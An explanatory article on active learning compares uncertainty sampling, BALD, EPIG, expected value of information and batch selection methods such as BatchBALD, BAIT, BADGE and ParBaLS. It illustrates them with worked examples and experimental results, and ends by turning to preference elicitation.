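*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is certain that the chance of rain is 50%. Another time, her best estimate is 20%, but she has little data and the true chance could be quite different. The first forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and the second 0.72 bits, so uncertainty sampling would choose the first. But another observation could improve the second forecast a good deal, while the first would stay at 50%.

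The forecaster's doubt about the 20% figure is reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty, which more data would remove. The 50% chance of rain is irreducible (or aleatoric). Customer messages have both kinds. If half of all readers would call a sarcastic message a complaint and half would not, paying one more reader to label it will improve the classifier very little.

A score called BALD tries to count only the reducible part. The learner keeps many versions of its model, each with different parameters θ and each plausible given the labels so far. It then compares the entropy of their average prediction with the average entropy of their separate predictions:

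$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)=H\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H\big[\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\big]$$

If every version puts the chance of rain at 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the score is zero. Suppose the 20% forecast is the average of two equally plausible versions, one predicting 5% and the other 35%. The first term is then 0.72 bits and the second is 0.61, so the score is 0.11. The learner therefore asks about the 20% forecast instead of the 50% one.

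BALD equals the expected information gain about the model's parameters from learning an example's label. This is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is the expected fall in the entropy of one on learning the other. Because mutual information is the same in both directions, the learner can instead compute how much the parameters would reveal about the label, which requires only predictions and no retraining. In 1992, David MacKay proposed using this measure to choose training data. The name comes from "Bayesian active learning by disagreement", a method that Neil Houlsby and colleagues published in 2011.

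The BALD score is only as reliable as the collection of models used to compute it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that BALD can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce uncertainty about a prediction, and suggests treating it as a rough measure of how much the next few labels would narrow down the model parameters.

### Information about the wrong examples

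Knowing more about the parameters doesn't always help with the predictions people need. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, prove this with an extreme case. A learner must predict the height of an unknown smooth curve between 0 and 1, but it takes its M measurements at the points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information it gains about the whole curve increases without limit, while the information it gains about the stretch between 0 and 1 falls to zero because every measurement is too far away.

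Real pools can cause the same problem. A large collection of text or images from the web contains many strange items, and models tend to disagree most about those. In a simulated task with 100,000 unlabelled points, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD chose points at the extremes of the data and produced a much less accurate classifier than random selection did. BALD performed worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more unusual points.

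Their remedy is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It requires a sample of target examples x\*, which resemble those the model will have to handle. The score is the expected fall in the entropy of a target's label y\* once the learner knows the candidate's label y:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H[p(y_*\mid x_*)]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[p(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)]\Big]$$

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces this measure to MacKay as well, who called it the mean marginal information gain.

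The 30 similar messages about an invoice layout each had a 40% chance of being a complaint, and so did one odd message that resembled nothing else in the pool. Uncertainty sampling gives all 31 the same score. BALD can even favour the odd one. If every version of the model is certain about it but 40% of them classify it as a complaint, it scores 0.97 bits, the maximum for a message with a 40% chance. Under EPIG, a label for one of the 30 provides 0.57 bits of information about each of the other 29, while a label for the odd message provides no information about any of them.

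The target examples don't need labels, and the learner doesn't need to be able to ask about them. A hospital could use private records as targets while buying labels only for public ones. In one of Bickford Smith and colleagues' tests, the learner had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but its pool contained all ten digits equally often. EPIG's lead over BALD was larger here than with a pool of only relevant digits. EPIG did well even when the learner drew its targets from the mixed pool. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Myopic Bayesian Decision Theory for Batch Active Learning*, also tested pools full of irrelevant classes. On one image collection, EPIG reached 88% accuracy, compared with 77% for random choice and 69% for BALD.

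### Information gain as the EVOI of one kind of decision

EPIG still makes no mention of actions or utilities, but Hu and Mussmann show that it follows from a particular choice of both. Suppose that the learner can buy one more label, for some candidate x, and must then state class probabilities for every example in a target set V. Its loss on each target is the log loss, −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability it gave to the true class. The derivation has four steps:

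1. Let q be the learner's posterior for one target after the answer. Stating probabilities p has an expected loss of −Σ q(y) ln p(y), which is lowest when p = q. The best action is therefore to report the posterior.
2. With p = q, the expected loss is −Σ q(y) ln q(y), which is the entropy of q.
3. Averaging over the possible answers and adding up over the targets gives the expected loss after the query, Σ H(Y_v | Y_x).
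4. Without the query the loss would be Σ H(Y_v), whichever candidate the learner was considering. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the value of the query.

In symbols, with every entropy taken given the labels so far,

$$\mathrm{EVOI}_{\log}(x)=\sum_{v\in V}\big[H(Y_v)-H(Y_v\mid Y_x)\big]=\sum_{v\in V} I(Y_v;Y_x)$$

where I is mutual information. The best query is the one whose label shares the most information with the target labels. Dividing the sum by the number of targets gives EPIG, apart from the unit, since natural logarithms measure information in nats instead of bits. Information gain about the targets is thus the EVOI for a learner whose only decision is to report probabilities and whose only cost is log loss. Roy and McCallum's log-loss method estimates the same quantity.

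Other losses lead to other measures of uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines the uncertainty in a set of beliefs as the lowest expected loss anyone holding them can achieve. For squared error this is the variance, and for log loss it is the entropy. If every wrong guess has a loss of 1, it is 1 − p₁, the least-confidence score. EVOI is then the expected fall in this uncertainty.

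Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, prove that, conversely, any measure of uncertainty from a broad class, including entropy, is the lowest expected loss in at least one decision problem. Someone who selects queries by entropy has therefore chosen a loss function, perhaps without realizing it.

An arbitrary loss is difficult to handle because the learner has to find the best action after every imagined answer. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) derives a formula that avoids this search for a large family of losses, including squared error, log loss, and versions of these that give some mistakes more weight. A protein designer, for example, may care more about accurate predictions for proteins that bind strongly. In the paper's experiments, choosing queries to suit a particular loss led to lower values of that loss than existing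 methods did.

### Mild or hot?

A second question for the dinner assistant shows how much a question's information and its value can differ. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer mild or hot curry. The right curry is worth 8.1 and the wrong one 7.9, so a curry chosen without knowing the preference is still worth 8 on average. The assistant can ask about the allergy or the spice, and both replies are completely reliable.

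| Question | Chance of the likelier reply | Information | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild or hot? | 50% | 1 bit | 0.1 |
| Any nut allergy? | 95% | 0.29 bits | 1.9 |

Uncertainty sampling chooses the spice question because its two answers are equally likely. Choosing by expected information gain about the user's tastes and allergies gives the same result, since the spice question carries more than three times as much information as the allergy question. But the answer to the spice question can only improve the meal from 8 to 8.1, while the answer to the allergy question usually leads to a better dish altogether. The allergy question's EVOI is 19 times as high.

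Asking about the allergy also makes the question about spice nearly worthless. If the user reports no allergy, the assistant orders satay, and the preferred strength of curry is irrelevant. The spice question matters only in the remaining 5% of cases, so its value falls from 0.1 to 0.005.

### When the rankings agree

The simpler score sometimes picks the same query. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for information gain in a standard regression model, where it depends only on the variance of the prediction and the variance of the noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, the query with the largest predictive variance also has the largest expected information gain about the model. BALD and EPIG tend to agree when parameters and predictions are closely tied, as in a linear model, where knowing more about the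 coefficients reduces the uncertainty in nearly every prediction.

Information gain and EVOI must agree when one answer is a noisier version of another. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) restates a theorem David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. If someone could imitate answer B by adding noise to answer A, without knowing the truth, then A is at least as valuable as B in every decision problem. A also carries at least as much information. For example, a reply about allergies that is right 90% of the time is never worse on either measure than one right 80% of the time.

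The theorem doesn't help compare questions about different things, such as spice and nuts. Even for one question, the information in a reply can shrink gradually while its value falls to zero. For example, the allergy reply that is right only 70% of the time is worthless but still carries about 0.02 bits.

### Comparing the two in experiments

Filstroff and colleagues tested selection rules on medical decisions. Their learner has to choose a treatment for a new patient and can request the outcomes of a few earlier patients. It estimates the probability that each treatment is best for the new patient, then requests the outcome expected to reduce the entropy of those probabilities the most.

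The experiments compared this rule with random choice, uncertainty sampling, information gain about the model, and a targeted rule based on information about the new patient's outcome under one treatment at a time. The targeted rule is close to EPIG with a single target. The three tasks were a synthetic one with four decisions, a partly simulated medical study with three, and real data on 606 people with suspected knee osteoarthritis, where the learner had to choose between five times for a follow-up examination.

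With ten queries per run and 200 runs per task, the decision-based rule made the most correct decisions on all three tasks. On the knee data, the other rules barely improved the decisions. The targeted rule did poorly overall even though it concentrated on the right patient, probably in part because it could spend queries on a treatment that was already unlikely to be the best.

The winning rule differs slightly from EVOI because it considers only which action is best, not by how much. Suppose the dinner assistant orders for two people. The first will have curry, but the assistant doesn't know how spicy it should be. The second may be unable to eat satay. The uncertainty about the best dish is 1 bit for the first person and 0.29 bits for the second. A learner that adds up these entropies asks about the spice, as before. Filstroff and colleagues scored each decision as right or wrong, so their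 experiments could not reveal this weakness.

Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024) used EVOI itself, which they called "expected decision utility gain", in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*. They trained a neural network on many simulated problems to choose queries that would raise the utility of the final decision. On the synthetic task from Filstroff and colleagues, the network made significantly more correct decisions than every earlier rule, including the one based on information about the best decision. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the network also made its own predictions and had been trained on similar problems. But the choice of queries accounts for part of the gain, since the network did worse when the researchers replaced its queries with random ones. It also did worse when they trained it to maximise only the gain from the next query.

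Rossa and colleagues report more mixed results. In one of their tasks, a learner takes 30 measurements to locate two hidden sources whose signals fade with distance. Some systems learned to choose measurements that reduce the final error, and others learned to gather as much information as possible. The researchers then trained a separate network to estimate the locations from the measurements each information-based system had chosen.

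| System | What it learned to do | Squared error (hundredths) | Information gathered (lower bound) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTION-BED | reduce squared error | 0.55 | 11.6 | 1,171 |
| ACTION-BED | reduce an error that rewards high precision | 2.8 | 17.1 | 1,184 |
| DAD | gather information | 5.6 | 12.9 | 1,214 |
| ALINE | gather information | 0.21 | 14.8 | 2,962 |
| Random choice | – | 22.4 | 8.3 | 31 |

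The first ACTION-BED system gathered less information than DAD but had a tenth of its squared error, which is consistent with its information being more useful. However, ALINE, which like DAD was trained to gather information, had the lowest error after about two and a half times as much training. The system that gathered the most information was never trained to do so. Much of the difference between these systems therefore comes from how easily each objective can be learned, regardless of how well it matches the task.

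The methods ranked differently in a harder task, where the learner had to work out the masses and lengths of a double pendulum by pushing its joints. ACTION-BED's squared error was about half of DAD's and a tenth of ALINE's.

Iqbal and Rainforth ran a comparison that depends less on training. A learner spreads 24 noisy measurements over 16 candidates, such as drug compounds, and then someone adopts one candidate or keeps the current option. Choosing measurements by a one-step EVOI rule led to better decisions than choosing them for information gain or at random.

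*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to choosing which of many language models to use for a set of prompts. Each query obtains the correct response to one prompt. The method selects prompts on which the models most likely to be the best give different responses. Disagreement among models that are unlikely to be the best has little effect on the selection. On all 23 datasets tested, the method needed fewer queries to find the best model than the strongest alternative did, with reductions of up to 82%. The alternatives included a margin rule and a rule based on disagreement among all the models.

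### The case for the simpler scores

Simple scores are fast to compute. Huang, Acerbi and colleagues timed the methods on the synthetic treatment task, where uncertainty sampling took 0.07 seconds to choose a query. The rule from Filstroff and colleagues took 572 seconds because it retrains its model for every imagined answer. The trained network took 0.015 seconds, but reproducing each experiment takes about ten hours on a graphics processor. If people are waiting to answer, or if labels are cheap, a slightly better query may not justify a delay of nine and a half minutes.

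The faults of uncertainty sampling do little harm on some data. Hu and Mussmann point out that most standard tests use images whose labels can be determined from the image with near certainty. Uncertainty sampling then has few examples with irreducible noise to select, and simple rules often do as well as more principled ones. They added two tables of customer records to their own tests because such data contain more noise.

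Information gain has an advantage over one-step EVOI when answers are useful only in combination, as with the two hidden coins. But the learner has to seek information about the coins themselves. Seeing one coin gives no information about whether the two match, so a rule that measures only information about the match assigns no value to seeing the first coin, just as one-step EVOI does.

EVOI also requires stating the utilities, which is impossible if nobody knows what the labels will be used for, as can happen with a public dataset that may serve hundreds of later users. *Active Inference with People* (2026) takes Lindley's distinction between gaining knowledge and reaching decisions and applies it to experiments on human participants. It recommends decision theory when some outcomes are better than others, as in clinical trials.

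Log loss is a reasonable default for such cases because it takes into account every threshold at which a user might act. Suppose a user acts on a possible complaint only when its probability is above some threshold c. The user's loss is c for acting on a false alarm and 1 − c for ignoring a real complaint. Adding up these losses for every threshold from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) on each, gives exactly the log loss. EPIG therefore suits a learner that serves many users with different thresholds, although the weights are largest for thresholds near 0 or 1.

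A utility that belongs to the wrong person can be worse than none. In another experiment from Iqbal and Rainforth, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical customer decides whether to accept it. Each inspection destroys some units. The manufacturer can make up to 30 inspections across 16 zones of the batch, and the customer suspects four of those zones in particular. The table gives the manufacturer's average loss from wrong decisions and destroyed units:

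| How the manufacturer chose inspections | Average loss |
|---|---|
| For its own decision, stopping once that was settled | 0.648 |
| At random, using all 30 inspections | 0.524 |
| For information, using all 30 inspections | 0.432 |
| For its own decision, using all 30 inspections | 0.414 |
| For the customer's decision, stopping once that was settled | 0.265 |

When the manufacturer inspected for its own benefit, it was soon satisfied and stopped, but the customer then accepted fewer than 1% of the batches. Inspecting without any decision in mind worked better. Inspecting to inform the customer's decision worked best, and the manufacturer then made 96% of its first five inspections in the four suspect zones.

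When only the likely decision rules of later users are known, Iqbal and Rainforth average the loss over those rules or plan for the worst of them. In the drug example, two hypothetical people with different rules and partly different candidates use the same measurements. Measurements chosen to serve both gave a lower average loss than those chosen for either one alone, and the advantage was greatest when the two had few candidates in common.

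## How does it differ from asking about varied examples?

Uncertainty and information scores rank queries individually, but a learner usually has to send out a batch of queries before it knows any of the answers. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) describes the alternative of sending one query at a time, in which a hospital finds a specialist to label one MRI scan, waits for the model to retrain, then finds another specialist for the next scan. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) notes that a single label is unlikely to make a measurable difference to a large neural network.

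A learner that fills a batch with its highest-scoring candidates may ask nearly the same question repeatedly. Diversity-based selection avoids this by choosing queries that differ from one another or that together cover the pool.

### Two near-copies

One label for the 30 messages about an invoice layout was worth 9.68 dollars before subtracting its cost. To find what a second label adds, suppose there is a 39% chance that the layout annoys customers. If it does, 96% of the messages are complaints, and if it doesn't, 4% are. These figures give the same probabilities as before, 40% at the start and 90% or 6.7% after one label.

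| Invoice messages labelled | Expected loss that remains | Value of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.00 | – |
| One | $2.32 | $9.68 |
| Two | $2.01 | $9.99 |

The second label adds only 31 cents of value and costs 50 cents. If a learner adds the two labels' separate scores, it gets an expected saving of $19.36, which is more than the entire expected loss of $12.

Suppose the pool also contains a smaller, unrelated group of messages about late parcels, where one label is worth 2 dollars. The best pair is one invoice message and one parcel message, worth 11.68 dollars together. But ranking messages by their individual scores puts all 30 invoice messages ahead of any parcel message.

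The remedy is to value the batch as a whole. For a batch S, the net value is

$$V(S)=L-\sum_{y_S}P(y_S\mid S)\,L(S,y_S)-\sum_{x\in S}c(x)$$

where y_S is one possible combination of answers and L(S, y_S) is the expected loss after receiving it. The formula has no separate term for variety and doesn't need one, since two copies reduce the expected loss hardly more than one does. It also recognises queries that are useful only together, such as looks at the two hidden coins.

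Near-copies hurt performance in experiments. Kirsch and colleagues made a collection of handwritten digits in which every training image appeared three times with slight noise. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random choice. On the original collection, its performance also fell substantially as the batch size rose from 1 to 40.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, found a similar problem with questions about which of two robot movements is better. They compared six ways of choosing batches of ten questions on five tasks, with 100 simulated users per task. Choosing the ten most informative questions ranked last overall. The best method on four tasks favoured informative questions but penalised similarity within the batch. On the fifth, the best method repeatedly found the two most similar questions and dropped the less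 informative one. The simulated users never made mistakes, so these results provide little evidence about how well the methods work when answers are unreliable.

### Covering the pool

Core-set selection, the method from Sener and Savarese, ignores the model's uncertainty and looks only at distances between examples. The network turns each example into a list of numbers, and similar examples should have similar lists. Let δ be the greatest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest labelled neighbour. If the model makes no errors on the labelled examples, then with probability at least 1 − γ its average loss over the pool is at most

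$$\delta\,(\lambda_{l}+\lambda_{\eta}LC)+\sqrt{\frac{L^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

Here λ_l and λ_η limit how quickly the loss and the true class probabilities can change with distance. L is the largest possible loss, C the number of classes and n the size of the pool. Only δ depends on which examples the learner chooses, so a new label improves the bound only if it reduces δ. A simple procedure repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything labelled or chosen so far.

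This procedure would soon select the odd message that resembles nothing else in the pool, because the bound depends on the worst-covered example, even if few others are near it. Labeling that message costs 50 cents, but its label is worth 40 cents.

TypiClust, from Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, looks for examples that have many close neighbours. It was designed for very small labelling budgets and works in three steps:

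1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool to produce useful descriptions of the examples.
2. Divide the examples into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus places in the batch. At least one cluster per place will then contain no labelled example.
3. From each of the largest unlabelled clusters, choose the most typical example, meaning the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

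In Hacohen and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell when they chose a random member of each cluster instead of a typical one, and also when they chose typical examples without clustering.

### Variety among uncertain examples

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, combined variety with uncertainty in a method called BADGE. It represents each candidate by a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that training on that example would make to the model. The true label is unknown, so BADGE uses the model's best guess, ŷ. For the final layer of the network, the part of the gradient belonging to class i is

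$$g_i(x)=\big(p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=\hat y]\big)\,z(x)$$

where p_i is the predicted probability of class i, z(x) is the network's description of the example, and the bracketed term is 1 for the guessed class and 0 otherwise. If a message has a 60% chance of being a complaint, the multipliers for the two classes are −0.4 and 0.4. At 95% they are −0.05 and 0.05, so the gradient is eight times shorter. Uncertain examples therefore have long gradients, and similar examples have gradients that point the same way.

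BADGE then builds the batch by random draws. Each candidate's chance of being drawn next is proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch, so a near-copy of a chosen example has almost no chance. Examples the model is confident about also rarely enter the batch, because their gradients are all close to zero and so close to one another.

Ash and colleagues tested BADGE on seven datasets, using several kinds of network and batches of 100 to 10,000 examples. It generally matched or beat the best of six alternatives. Core-set selection often did worse than random choice on complex data when the network was poorly suited to the data, because distances between the network's representations of examples were then not very meaningful.

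None of these methods estimates what a label is worth, so they can fill a batch of a given size but cannot determine whether the last few queries are worth their cost.

### Why exact batch values are expensive

To value a batch exactly, the learner must consider every combination of answers. Ten queries have 1,024 combinations if each query has two possible labels, and ten billion if each has ten. There are also too many batches to compare. Biyik and colleagues calculate that there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten queries from a shortlist of 200.

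A learner can avoid comparing every possible batch by adding one query at a time, always the one that most improves the batch so far. It still has to account for the possible combinations of answers, which BatchBALD, BAIT and ParBaLS do in different ways.

**BatchBALD** extends BALD by measuring how much all the labels in a batch would together reveal about the model's parameters θ:

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta)=H(y_1,\dots,y_b)-\sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H(y_i\mid\theta)$$

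In the invoice example, θ is whether the layout annoys customers, and the learner's uncertainty about it is 0.97 bits. Each label carries 0.72 bits of information about θ. Adding the two scores gives 1.44 bits, which is more than the 0.97 bits there are to learn, while the joint score is 0.87 bits. The 0.57-bit difference is the information the two labels share with each other. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that, for a batch of any size, the sum of the separate scores exceeds the joint score by exactly the information the labels share.

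The joint score has diminishing returns, so adding queries greedily achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. The first entropy in the formula covers all combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues computed it exactly for roughly the first four queries in each batch and estimated it for later queries from 10,000 sampled combinations.

With batches of ten, BatchBALD needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy on the handwritten digits, while BALD needed 250. It did almost as well as querying one image at a time, and the repeated images did not hurt its performance. On a collection of letters and digits with 47 classes, it beat random choice, which BALD failed to do. Larger batches are harder because the number of model versions needed to represent the possible answers grows exponentially with batch size. Hu and Mussmann left BatchBALD out of their tests with batches of 20 because it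 was too slow.

**BAIT**, from Ash, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Gone Fishing*, uses a score that does not depend on the answers at all. In Bayesian linear regression, the expected squared error that remains after labelling a batch S is

$$\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Lambda_S^{-1}\Sigma\big),\qquad \Lambda_S=\sum_{x\in S}xx^{\top}+\lambda\sigma^2 I$$

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, λ is the precision of the learner's initial beliefs, I is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Λ_S describes how precisely the labels determine each combination of parameters, and Σ describes how much each combination affects predictions across the pool. The formula contains no labels, so the learner can score a batch before anyone labels it. The batch with the lowest score has the highest EVOI under squared-error loss.

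The formula automatically gives less value to labelling a copy of an example that is already labelled. For a model with one parameter, where σ² = 1, λ = 0.1 and every x equals 1, the remaining error after n labels is 1/(0.1 + n). It falls from 10 to 0.91 after the first label and to 0.48 after the second.

For neural networks, BAIT applies a similar formula to the final layer. It selects twice as many examples as the batch needs, then removes half of them one at a time, always dropping the example whose removal worsens the objective least. Hu and Mussmann show that BAIT's objective for classifiers can also be derived by minimising the expected loss, using approximations that become accurate as labels accumulate.

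One of Ash and colleagues' simulations shows why Σ matters. The examples came in 100 unrelated kinds, some much more common than others. A rule that selected only for variety worked through the kinds in turn, however rare they were. BAIT concentrated on the common ones and had a significantly lower error. In tests with neural networks, BAIT matched or outperformed BADGE, core-set selection, least confidence and random choice. Its main disadvantage is that with k classes it takes roughly k times as long as BADGE to choose each example.

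### ParBaLS

Hu and Mussmann's own method, Partial Batch Label Sampling (ParBaLS), samples possible answers and pretends to receive them. It uses EPIG, the score for information about the examples the model will have to handle, and builds a batch as follows:

1. Train a model on the real labels, and use its predictions to draw m complete sets of made-up labels for the pool. These are called pseudo-labels.
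2. Make m copies of the model, one for each set.
3. Compute every candidate's EPIG score under each copy, average the m scores, and add the candidate with the highest average to the batch.
4. Update each copy as if its own pseudo-label for the chosen example were real.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batch is full. Then discard the pseudo-labels and ask people for the real ones.

Suppose the first choice is an invoice message. Whether a copy's pseudo-label for it is "complaint" or not, that copy's predictions for the other invoice messages become much more certain. A second invoice message would then improve the copies little, so a parcel message can now have the higher average score.

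The error from using only m sets shrinks in proportion to 1/√m and does not depend on the size of the batch. A simpler version, ParBaLS-MAP, uses a single set containing the most likely label for each example.

Hu and Mussmann tested the method in ten settings, with five runs in each. Two used tables of customer records. Four used image collections, with one class to be separated from all the rest, and four used the same collections with a pool full of irrelevant classes. The classifier was Bayesian logistic regression, which keeps a posterior over its parameters, and for images it worked from the output of a fixed pretrained network. Most settings began with 500 random labels and used batches of 10. The three marked with an asterisk began with 100 and used batches of 20. The table shows final accuracy in per cent:

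| Setting | Random | Least confidence | BatchBALD | Top-scoring EPIG | ParBaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers* | 87.2 | 89.2 | – | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Credit card fraud* | 92.7 | 92.9 | – | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, one class against the rest | 96.8 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-100, one class against the rest | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| iWildCam, one class against the rest | 91.1 | 93.4 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
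| fMoW, one class against the rest | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10, irrelevant classes | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-100, irrelevant classes | 77.4 | 74.0 | 63.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| iWildCam, irrelevant classes* | 74.2 | 79.4 | – | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| fMoW, irrelevant classes | 19.2 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 28.0 | 31.4 |

ParBaLS averaged higher than random choice in all ten settings, least confidence in seven, and BatchBALD in five of the seven where both ran. Allowing for variation between runs, ParBaLS was among the best methods in nine settings, least confidence in five, and BatchBALD in three.

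Most of ParBaLS's largest leads came from EPIG, which handles irrelevant classes well, and not from the way ParBaLS builds batches. In those four settings, it gained at most 3.4 points over taking the top-scoring EPIG examples, and on fMoW the gain was well within the variation between runs. Batches of 10 or 20 may also be too small for redundancy to do much harm. Hu and Mussmann did not compare ParBaLS with core-set selection, BADGE or BAIT.

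### Few labels or many

Whether variety or uncertainty matters more depends on how many labels the learner can afford. Hacohen and colleagues explain this with a model in which 80% of examples are easy to learn and 20% are hard. With m₁ labels for easy examples and m₂ for hard ones, the error is

$$0.8\,e^{-m_1}+0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}$$

At the start, labelling easy examples reduces the error 40 times as fast as labelling hard ones. If the learner labels both kinds in proportion to their numbers, this advantage disappears after ln(40)/0.78, or about 4.7, labels, and hard examples become the better choice. A learner that could calculate the true fall in error would switch at the right moment, but uncertainty sampling favours hard examples from the beginning.

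A common explanation for the early failure of uncertainty sampling is that a model trained on few labels estimates its uncertainty poorly. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by training another network on every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and using its more reliable uncertainty estimates to choose examples. This worked even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. Hard examples are therefore the wrong ones to learn from first, even when the uncertainty estimates are reliable.

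With one to ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust did much better than random choice, while the other methods tested, including BADGE and core-set selection, did no better than random. With ten labels chosen by TypiClust, a system that also learned from unlabelled photographs reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. TypiClust loses its advantage when labels are plentiful. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reports that picking the least typical example in each cluster then beats random choice.

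The switching point varies between problems and is hard to know in advance. The same paper proposes a test for deciding which kind of rule to use, but Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, got inconsistent results when they tried to reproduce it. Their own method changes gradually from one kind of rule to the other. It scores a set S of labelled and chosen examples by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}U(x_n)\max_{x'\in S}k(x_n,x')$$

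where N is the number of examples in the pool, U is the model's uncertainty about an example, and k measures similarity, from 1 for identical examples down to 0. A second copy adds nothing, because it leaves the maximum unchanged.

When labels are few, Bae and colleagues correct the model's overconfidence. This makes U nearly equal for all examples, so the method chooses examples only for how well they cover the pool. As labels accumulate, they narrow the range over which k counts examples as similar. Eventually each label covers only its own example, and the method becomes uncertainty sampling. On five image collections, it matched or beat the best existing methods in nearly every case, with both small and large budgets.

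Variety is also safer when the model's predictions are unreliable, provided the distances come from a network that describes the examples well. It may help, too, when nobody knows what people will later want to predict. For example, a set that covers the pool of customer messages could be used to sort them by complaint today and by product next year, although the same messages would need new labels for the second task. This argument rests on how coverage works rather than on experiments.

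### Recent comparisons, and random choice

In tests from 2026, the better method again depended on the labeling budget. In the ImageNet comparison by Lejeune Herman and colleagues, TypiClust did far better than entropy when there were few labels. Their own method relies on uncertainty once there are many labels.

*Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) compared its gradient-based rule with random choice, entropy, BADGE and the farthest-point procedure used in core-set selection. On newsgroup posts, the new rule was usually among the best, BADGE and the farthest-point procedure were close, and entropy and random choice generally lagged. On a tabular dataset, BADGE and entropy often improved fastest early on, but most of the non-random rules finished with nearly the same results. Differences were smaller on images. In one image test, random choice did about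 as well as BADGE when more labels were allowed, while the farthest-point procedure lost accuracy midway and then recovered.

Random choice therefore remains a strong baseline. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that other rules may do no better when there are very few labels, when batches are large, or when the data the model is used on differ from the pool. It cites one purely diversity-based rule that needed as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. Ash and colleagues also found random choice surprisingly effective in their regression tests with BAIT.

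Random choice also has no settings to adjust. Changing another rule's settings usually changes which examples it selects, so trying several versions can require several sets of labels. Developers may need still more labels to check which version works best, and all these extra labels can cancel out the rule's savings. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* found that studies almost never count the labels used for checking in the labelling budget.

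## Why can these queries reveal the preferences that matter to a decision?

Most of the queries so far have been about facts that any careful reader could supply, such as whether a message is a complaint or which digit an image shows. But only the person concerned can say what they want, and they have too many preferences to ask about them all. A film service could question a user for hours about actors, endings and subtitles, and most of the answers would not change its recommendation for tonight.

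EVOI works the same way for preferences as for facts. The unknown is now the person's utility function, which gives a number for how good each outcome would be for them, and the decision is what to recommend or do. The learner calculates an option's expected utility by averaging its value over all the utility functions the person might have, weighting each by its probability.

### Three films

Suppose a film service has three films and two equally common kinds of user:

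| Film | Value to a horror fan | Value to a romance fan | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a horror film | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B, a romance | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C, a comedy | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the service asks nothing, it recommends the comedy, which is worth 7. It could instead ask, "A or C?" A horror fan picks A and a romance fan picks C, so the answer shows which kind of fan the user is. The service then recommends A to the horror fan and B to the romance fan, and each film is worth 10 to the person who gets it. The question's EVOI is 10 − 7 = 3.

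Now suppose the service also has a documentary, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5 to any user. Even at 5 it is worse than the comedy, so a question about it has an EVOI of zero. A utility function covers many preferences, but a question has value only if it helps distinguish between options that might be best.

### Choosing a prenatal test

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) used this idea to advise pregnant women on testing for chromosomal abnormalities. A woman could have either of two tests, both of which increase the risk of miscarriage, or no test. She might then have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. The best plan depends heavily on how she weighs the possible outcomes, but doctors often recommended testing to every woman over 35.

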